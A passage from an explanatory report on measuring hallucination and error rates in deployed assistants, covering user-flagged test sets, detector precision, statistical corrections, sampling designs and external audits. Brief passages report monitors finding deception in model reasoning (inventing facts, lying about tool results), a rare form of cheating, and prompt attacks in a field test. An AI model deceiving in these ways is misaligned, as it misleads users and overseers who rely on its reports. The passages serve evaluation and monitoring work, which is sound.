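To rewrite a correction, the system adds it to the collection and asks the assistant the original question and several paraphrases. If the search misses the correction or the reply doesn't cite it, a language model reads the documents that ranked higher and revises the correction's title, text and sample questions. The system repeats this up to three times, for a total of about $0.31 per correction. Adding sample questions without testing costs about a cent and achieved 72.9% and 58.9% on the real questions, so a team with many corrections could reasonably start with that.

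The real questions are a better guide to what will happen in use, but they may still be too easy. Hazoom and colleagues found them by searching for close matches to the original question and discarding candidates below a similarity threshold, so the test would leave out questions from customers who describe the same problem in quite different words.

When an LLM judge assessed the replies themselves, 73.4% fully reflected the correction after rewriting, compared with 52.2% for the plain version. The judge had been tuned on a sample of human labels and agreed well with them (kappa above 0.80).

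A correction would also be a problem if the search returned it for unrelated questions. In 1,400 random questions, the search returned a new correction document 20 times, and on inspection all 20 questions were about the topic of the correction. The team then hid the corrections from a random 20% of users for five days. Compared with the trend among other users, those users became 11.44% less likely to give a thumbs-up. The p-value was 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the result measures satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

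Rewriting can also change what a correction means. In the password example, the user wrote only that analysts can view team members but can't reset passwords. The rewritten document says the reset action is "hidden" from analysts, while one of the sample questions describes it as "greyed out". These details may have a source, since Hazoom and colleagues instruct the model to add no facts beyond the correction and the context it receives, and the published example paraphrases a real case. But the two descriptions are unlikely to both be right. The person who approves a correction should see the final version as well as the user's comment.

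The speed of correction also matters, because the assistant keeps giving the wrong answer until the error is fixed. Bang and colleagues define the "correction lag" as the time from the feedback until the system consistently gives corrected answers to questions with the same meaning. In their experiments, however, they measure only the time until the updated system is ready for the next question, which makes a store of corrections seem to work almost instantly. For a bank, the lag also includes the days that a correction waits for approval, and it continues for as long as the search misses the new document. The bank can measure the lag simply by asking a few paraphrases of the disputed question every day until the assistant answers all of them correctly.

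### OpenAI's user-flagged test set

Developers can also use reports to test new models. OpenAI keeps past ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has newer models answer them. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it reports whether the new reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. These two measures can differ. If a bank's customer had flagged a reply that gave a closing fee of $60 when the correct fee was $40, a new reply of $50 would contain a factual error but would not repeat the flagged one.

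| New reply | Any error? | Repeats the reported error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Closing costs $60." | Yes | Yes |
| "Closing costs $25." | Yes | No |
| "Closing costs $40." | No | No |
| "I have no information about closing fees." | No | No |

A model can stop repeating the reported error by making a new one or by declining to answer, so a bank that builds such a test should report false refusals next to both measures. It should also keep the passages from the original conversation, because a fee the model misstated in March may be the correct fee by September.

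OpenAI has used flagged conversations for several releases in 2026:

| Model | Compared with | Errors of any kind | Repeats of the reported error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | Not part of the announcement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer | Significantly fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer | Significantly fewer |

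The 37.3% figure from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) is based on the number of inaccurate claims, while the later measure is based on the number of replies with at least one error. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's replies as tighter and less wordy. A model that makes 30% fewer claims, with the same share of them wrong, will make 30% fewer inaccurate claims, so some of the reduction may come from shorter replies.

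OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra show the rates in charts and describe them only in words in the text. The GPT-6 Astra card adds that the gains are largest at very low latency and reasoning settings. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the same test. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

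OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a separate "internal hallucination benchmark" with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably have nothing to do with errors that users flagged. They appear among the alignment results, where the text describes an evaluation of misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities. Astra did about three times better on that evaluation, which matches the ratio between the two percentages.

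The 4.2% figure also changed temporarily. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run. These changes are small in absolute terms, but they raised the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from 2.9 to 4.7 while the lower figures were posted. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items for this benchmark.

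### Why flagged conversations exaggerate errors and favour different models

OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher on the flagged conversations than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that are especially prone to hallucination. Estimating the ordinary rate requires a sample that doesn't depend on user reports. Comparing models has a less obvious problem, which an invented example can show.

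Models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. They share 40 of these errors. The bank has been using model A, and customers report all 100 of its errors. The bank turns those questions into a test and runs both models:

- A gets 100 of the 100 questions wrong, if it answers as before.
- B gets 40 of the 100 wrong.

B appears to make 60% fewer errors, although the two models are equally accurate. If the bank had been using B, the same procedure would have favoured A. In practice A wouldn't repeat every error, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but the test would still be biased against A.

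Testing both models on every question that either one got wrong makes the comparison fair. There are 160 such questions, and each model gets 100 of them wrong, or 62.5%. That is still more than six times the true error rate of 10%.

The size of this effect in OpenAI's test is hard to judge, because the conversations come from users of "prior models" and OpenAI's descriptions of the test don't break them down by model. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra puts Sol at a disadvantage. If they all came from much older models, both Sol and Astra have an advantage, and the comparison between them could have little bias.

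GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. A model that merely replaced its predecessors' mistakes with its own would show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on both measures, which is harder to explain this way. For a bank choosing between two models, the overall error rate is more informative, while the repeat rate is more useful for confirming that a particular problem no longer occurs.

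### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

A test built from user reports can contain only errors that somebody noticed. Whether a customer can notice an error depends on what they know, which differs by type of error. The table shows what to expect for each type in the bank's case.

| Error | During the chat | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History contradiction about the customer's own account | Easy to notice, since the customer knows the facts | |
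| Contradiction of the assistant's own earlier reply | Noticeable if the customer remembers that reply or scrolls up | |
| Irrelevant reply | Usually easy to notice, and leads to a rephrased question | |
| Evidence contradiction, such as a $60 fee | Hard to notice without reading the fee schedule | When the bank charges $40, if the customer compares |
| Unsupported addition, such as "five working days" | Hard to notice | When the account is still open on the sixth day |
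| False acceptance | Looks like any other answer | When the answer turns out to be wrong, if it does |
| False refusal | The refusal is obvious, but not that the passages contained the answer | If a member of staff gives the answer |

Users are also more likely to report some errors than others. If a bank charges $40 to close an account, a customer who was told that closing is free will probably write to complain about the charge. One who was told the fee is $60 may keep the account and never learn that the fee was lower, so the error harms the customer but goes unreported.

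Even people who are looking for errors find them hard to spot in long, fluent replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare pairs of revisions but gave up on doing so at scale, because the replies were too long for readers to track small details and the topics required too much expertise. Their two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, also couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors. Ordinary users have less time and often ask because they don't know the answer.

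In an example from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, a user uploads some algebra and asks whether it looks okay. The older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, first approves the work, then notices that the solution fails and wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. The user had actually moved some terms incorrectly. To notice the assistant's mistake, the user would have had to redo the step they got wrong.

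Reports will therefore contain too many errors about the customer's own circumstances and too few about the bank's rules. The filters published by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and by Hazoom and colleagues have the opposite effect, because they set aside feedback that matters to only one user. This removes many of the history contradictions that customers are best placed to report. A bank that copied either filter would lose its strongest evidence, and the remaining errors would still be mainly those that a customer happened to know about.

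Other records can reveal some unreported errors. The bank has a record of what it charged each customer who closed an account, and its logs contain the fee that the assistant quoted. Matching the two would find the customer who was told $60, paid $40 and didn't report the error. It won't find the customer who kept an account open because of the quoted fee, so somebody also has to check replies that nobody complained about.

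## Estimating how often each type occurs in a deployed assistant

Checking replies that nobody complained about is slow, and companies rarely publish the results. The appendix to K-FinHallu includes one such result, from a financial assistant in Korea.

### A field test in Korea

Cho and colleagues describe an internal field test of an assistant that was already in service. Human assessors read 2,265 replies and flagged 960 of them, or 42.4%, as errors. That category was broad. Besides hallucinations, it covered outdated reference documents, answers that needed trimming, and poor handling of prompt attacks (messages meant to make the assistant break its rules). Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged replies closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimated rate for all replies is

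960/2,265 × 224/434 = 0.424 × 0.516 ≈ 21.9%

This is right only if the assessors missed no hallucinations among the 1,305 replies they didn't flag. If 5% of those were hallucinated, the true rate would be 24.8%.

The 21.9% estimate also requires the 434 inspected replies to be typical of the 960 flagged ones, and Cho and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If the experts started with the most obvious hallucinations, 21.9% is too high. The rate could be anywhere from 9.9%, if none of the 526 uninspected replies were hallucinations, to 33.1%, if all were. If the selection was random, the range narrows to about 20% to 24%.

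It is also unclear who asked the questions. Some may have come from testers rather than ordinary customers, because the test was internal and included prompt attacks.

The table compares the hallucinations in the field test with those that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash produced when they wrote new replies to 404 benchmark questions. The last three columns show percentages of each system's hallucinations.

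| Type | Field test, cases | Field test | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 82 | 36.6 | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| False acceptance | 65 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction | 45 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 14.7 |
| Irrelevant reply | 21 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| False refusal | 11 | 4.9 | 86.9 | 4.4 |
| All hallucinations | 224 | 100 | 100 (214 cases) | 100 (68 cases) |

Of the 45 contradictions in the field test, 22 were wrong numbers, 11 were misunderstood financial terms, one was a changed qualifier, and 11 were conflicts with earlier turns. Those 11 history contradictions made up 4.9% of the hallucinations, or about 1.1% of all replies. With so few cases, their true share of the hallucinations could easily be from 3% to 9%. The count of 11 may also be too low, because the four kinds of contradiction overlap.

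The three mixes differ so much partly because the systems differ in which questions they answer. The benchmark evidently included 52 unanswerable questions. Gemini answered 85% of those and GPT-4o answered 27%, but GPT-4o also declined 53% of the answerable questions. A different share of unanswerable questions would change both models' mixes even if the models stayed the same.

The field test also used live search. Cho and colleagues gave the two models prepared passages that either contained the answer or clearly didn't. A live search often returns something in between, and a model may fill the gap with an invented detail. The field-test replies may also have been longer, since some needed trimming, and longer replies have more room for additions. Finally, experts labelled the field test, whereas GPT-5-mini labelled the fresh replies by comparing them with the original answer and its supporting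 text.

A bank therefore can't use the Korean percentages as estimates for its own assistant, and Cho and colleagues expect the mix to change with a service's settings. But the field test shows that a plausible assistant can have few false refusals and many unsupported additions, which is nearly the opposite of what GPT-4o's results suggest.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

Experts are expensive, so it is tempting to run a detector on every reply and report the share it flags. But that share depends on the detector's mistakes as well as on the assistant's. If θ is the share of replies that are hallucinated, r is the detector's recall, and f is its false alarm rate (the share of good replies that it flags), then

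precision = rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

In K-FinHallu's test, θ was 0.5. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest F1, 0.860, with recall of 0.839 and precision of 0.883. These figures imply that it flagged about 45 of the 404 good replies, a false alarm rate of 0.11.

Suppose the bank runs the detector on 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 42 of the wrong replies and about 106 of the 950 good ones. Only 42 of the 148 flags are correct, so precision falls from 0.88 to 0.28, although the detector hasn't changed.

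The table applies the same calculation to four detectors from the benchmark. The 21.9% column uses the rate from the field test.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 50% | At 21.9% | At 5% | At 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.839 | 0.111 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.795 | 0.077 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.614 | 0.064 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
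| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.884 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Qwen3-32B misses well over a third of the hallucinations, but at a 5% error rate its flags are more reliable than Gemini-2.5-Flash's because it raises fewer false alarms. A team that reviews every flag by hand may therefore prefer it.

Recall can also change in deployment because detectors catch some types of error more easily than others. Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to plant the errors in their test, with each model preparing half. As a detector, Gemini-2.5-Flash caught 87% of the unsupported additions in GPT-4o's half but only 69% in its own. For irrelevant replies, the figures were 93% and 68%. If the error types occurred in the same proportions as in the field test, Gemini-2.5-Flash's overall recall would be about 0.88 on GPT-4o's half and 0.73 on its own.

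### Correcting the flagged share for detector error

The flagged share p consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives an estimate of the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now use it for LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in terms of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 − f). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the form given here and also requires r to be greater than f, meaning that the judge does better than random guessing.

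In the example of 1,000 replies, the detector flagged 14.8%. The corrected rate is

(0.148 − 0.111) / (0.839 − 0.111) = 0.037 / 0.728 ≈ 5.1%

which is close to the true 5%. Unfortunately, the result is very sensitive to f. A sample of 404 good replies can only establish that f is probably between 0.08 and 0.14. At those two values, the corrected rate is about 9% and 1%, respectively. If people had simply labelled 400 randomly chosen replies and found 20 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.3% to 7.6%, with no detector at all.

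The correction is even less stable for a weak detector. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, r − f. For Llama-3.1-8B, r − f is only 0.074, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by more than 13 points.

A judge with low recall may flag nothing whether errors are rare or common, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for LLM judges that monitor agents handling transactions over several turns, and in its headline case the judge flagged nothing. When such a judge flags one case in ten, the paper puts the true rate at 29% to 56%. It offers this range only as an illustration, because the recall refers to patterns of error and the flagged share refers to individual turns.

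To use the correction, a team needs its own values of r and f, estimated from replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing how many correct and incorrect replies to label so that the confidence interval is shorter. With a detector like Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 5% of replies hallucinated, the best ratio is about 16 correct replies to each hallucinated one. A random sample would have a ratio of about 19 to 1, so a team has little reason to collect extra hallucinations for this purpose.

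The bank also needs to measure the values again when it changes its answering model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing them requires the judge to be equally accurate on every model's replies. Gemini-2.5-Flash's results differed between the two halves of K-FinHallu, which is a reason to doubt that the judge would be equally accurate across models.

The same paper describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust them:

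rate = labelled rate + λ × (share flagged among all replies − share flagged in the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 400 random replies and find that 5.0% are hallucinated. The detector flags 16.0% of those 400 but only 14.8% of the month's replies, so the sample probably contains slightly too many hallucinated replies. The weight λ depends on how closely the flags follow the human labels, and its best value here is about 0.27. The adjusted rate is 5.0% + 0.27 × (14.8% − 16.0%), or 4.7%. The gain in precision is modest, about what the bank would get from labelling 25% more replies, but it takes almost no extra work.

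Any corrected rate needs a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in r and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a worked example from another field, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. Among pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values for the judge's accuracy, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

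They drew whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. A bank should draw whole conversations for the same reason. If the assistant misreads the age of an account once, three later replies may be wrong too, and treating the four errors as independent would make the interval too narrow.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose the bank's assistant writes 20,000 replies a month, and 5% of them contain hallucinations. The simplest plan is to have people label 600 randomly chosen replies, using the passages and history stored with each. They should find about 30 replies with hallucinations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 7.0%.

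This is enough for the overall rate but not for rare types. If one hallucination in twenty is a history contradiction, as in the Korean test, the sample will contain one or two, and there is a 22% chance that it will contain none. (When a random sample of n replies contains no examples of a type, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.5% here.)

The same amount of labelling goes further with help from a detector:

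1. Run the detector on all 20,000 replies. One like Gemini-2.5-Flash would flag about 2,960.
2. Draw 300 flagged and 300 unflagged replies at random.
3. Shuffle them, so that the labellers don't know which ones the detector flagged.
4. Have two people label each reply independently, and a third settle any disagreements.
5. Weight each group by its share of the month's replies.

The labellers might confirm 84 of the flagged replies and find 3 hallucinations among the unflagged ones. The estimated rate is then

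0.148 × 84/300 + 0.852 × 3/300 = 4.1% + 0.9% = 5.0%

The margin of error is roughly 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the simple random sample, and there are 87 hallucinations to sort by type instead of 30. Checking unflagged replies also avoids the Korean estimate's assumption that nobody had missed anything. The detector's recall and false alarm rate don't appear in the formula, so a poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

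The weights also affect the estimate for each type. Each flagged reply in the sample represents about 10 replies from the month, and each unflagged one represents about 57. If the labellers find one history contradiction in each group, the estimate for the month is about 67, with about 57 of them from the single unflagged reply. That estimate is far too uncertain to report as a rate, but it is a good reason to look for more examples.

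That search doesn't need to be random. The team can read all the replies that users reported, or prompt an LLM judge to look only for conflicts with the history. For its own tests, OpenAI similarly recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks and representative conversations for the range of problems likely in ordinary use. Examples from a targeted search show what goes wrong and make good test cases, but they shouldn't count toward the rate unless the team treats reported replies as a third group with its own weight.

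Labellers' mistakes distort a rate in the same way as a detector's. If labellers catch every hallucination but wrongly mark 3% of the good replies as hallucinations, a true rate of 5% will appear as nearly 8%. It helps to include some replies with known labels and measure how often labellers get them wrong.

The bank should also decide whether to count replies or conversations. A manager who wants to know how many customers receive a wrong answer needs the rate per conversation. If 5% of replies were hallucinated and errors were independent, about 26% of six-reply conversations would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the actual figure would probably be lower, though still well above 5%.

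### OpenAI's measurements on ordinary ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one of the few published measurements on questions typical of ordinary use. OpenAI had the models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims and looked for errors, which measures factuality rather than faithfulness.

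With browsing enabled, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 (main) made fewer claims than GPT-4o, but a smaller share of them were wrong, so shorter replies explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5 (thinking) made nearly as many correct claims as o3 with far fewer errors.

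The absolute rates are less certain. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the extracted claims they checked. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers. But nobody can correct the published rates from a single agreement figure, because that requires the grader's recall and false alarm rate. The correction could be large. If the grader caught every error but wrongly marked 3% of correct claims, the true rate would be about 1.5% for GPT-5 (thinking) and 10.2% for GPT-4o. The gap between the models would then be wider than in the table.

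OpenAI published two further results for GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers to a set of ChatGPT queries were free of errors with search, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1. Without search, the figures were 88.0% and 87.3%. The share of answers containing an error therefore fell by about 30% with search, from 8.8% to 6.1%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that GPT-5.2 is on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on representative prompts. The announcement's figures are for maximum reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference.

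The 4.8% figure for GPT-5 (thinking) covers only major errors and the 6.1% figure for GPT-5.2 covers any error, so the difference does not show that errors rose. The system card also gives a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including finance and law, with browsing enabled. If this rate is a share of claims, like the card's main measure, a reply with seven claims could still have up to a 7% chance of containing an error.

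For the same card, OpenAI used monitors to read the model's reasoning in large samples of live conversations from a trial before release. They found deception in 1.6% for GPT-5.2, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's definition of deception includes inventing facts or citations and lying about what a tool returned, so it overlaps with some of the errors a retrieval-based assistant makes. But it also covers other behavior, such as promising to work in the background, and the card doesn't give a separate rate for each kind.

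The hallucination sections of OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain only the user-flagged test, which can't provide an ordinary error rate. For other problems, OpenAI now estimates rates by replaying a random sample of conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They choose random user messages from recent conversations, keep each conversation through the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts each kind of misbehavior. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

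The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts of how often each kind of misbehavior would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming no change. Across all 20 kinds, they were no more accurate than that assumption on average. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a form of cheating that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

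Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. For a retrieval-based assistant, the replay would also differ if documents had changed since the original conversations.

A random sample also represents only the conversations eligible for it. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. Their rates may not apply to these groups, some of which, such as people who upload long documents, could well see different errors.

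OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 applies the method to a category called "fabricated facts". OpenAI describes the forecast rate as very low and says the grader for this category has lower precision than others. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand will produce 100 false cases per 100,000 replies even if the model never invents anything.

### Audits by outsiders

Outside auditors can't draw a random sample of a company's conversations, so they have to write or collect their own questions. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 31% had problems with sourcing, according to Advanced Television's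 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

"Significant issue" covers much more than hallucination. The journalists also checked for missing context and for opinions presented as fact, and a missing or misleading source counted even if the answer was correct. The 45% is therefore more comparable to the 42.4% of Korean replies that assessors flagged for any error than to the 21.9% estimated to be hallucinations, although the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

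In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the best-known audit of specialised retrieval products, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search collections of legal documents before answering. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating the problem. Some questions contained false premises to test whether a tool would correct the user, so a lawyer who rarely makes such mistakes might see fewer errors. The products have also had two years to improve.

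More recent audits suggest that a single error rate can miss some failures. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend credibility to conspiracy theories. Many of those answers would pass a check of individual claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of reports on its own benchmark. The title of the first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests another difficulty, which is that an assistant's answers can change from one day to the next. An auditor who asks each question once can't tell an occasional error from a constant one, but can distinguish them by asking the same questions several times over a few days and reporting how often each answer was wrong.
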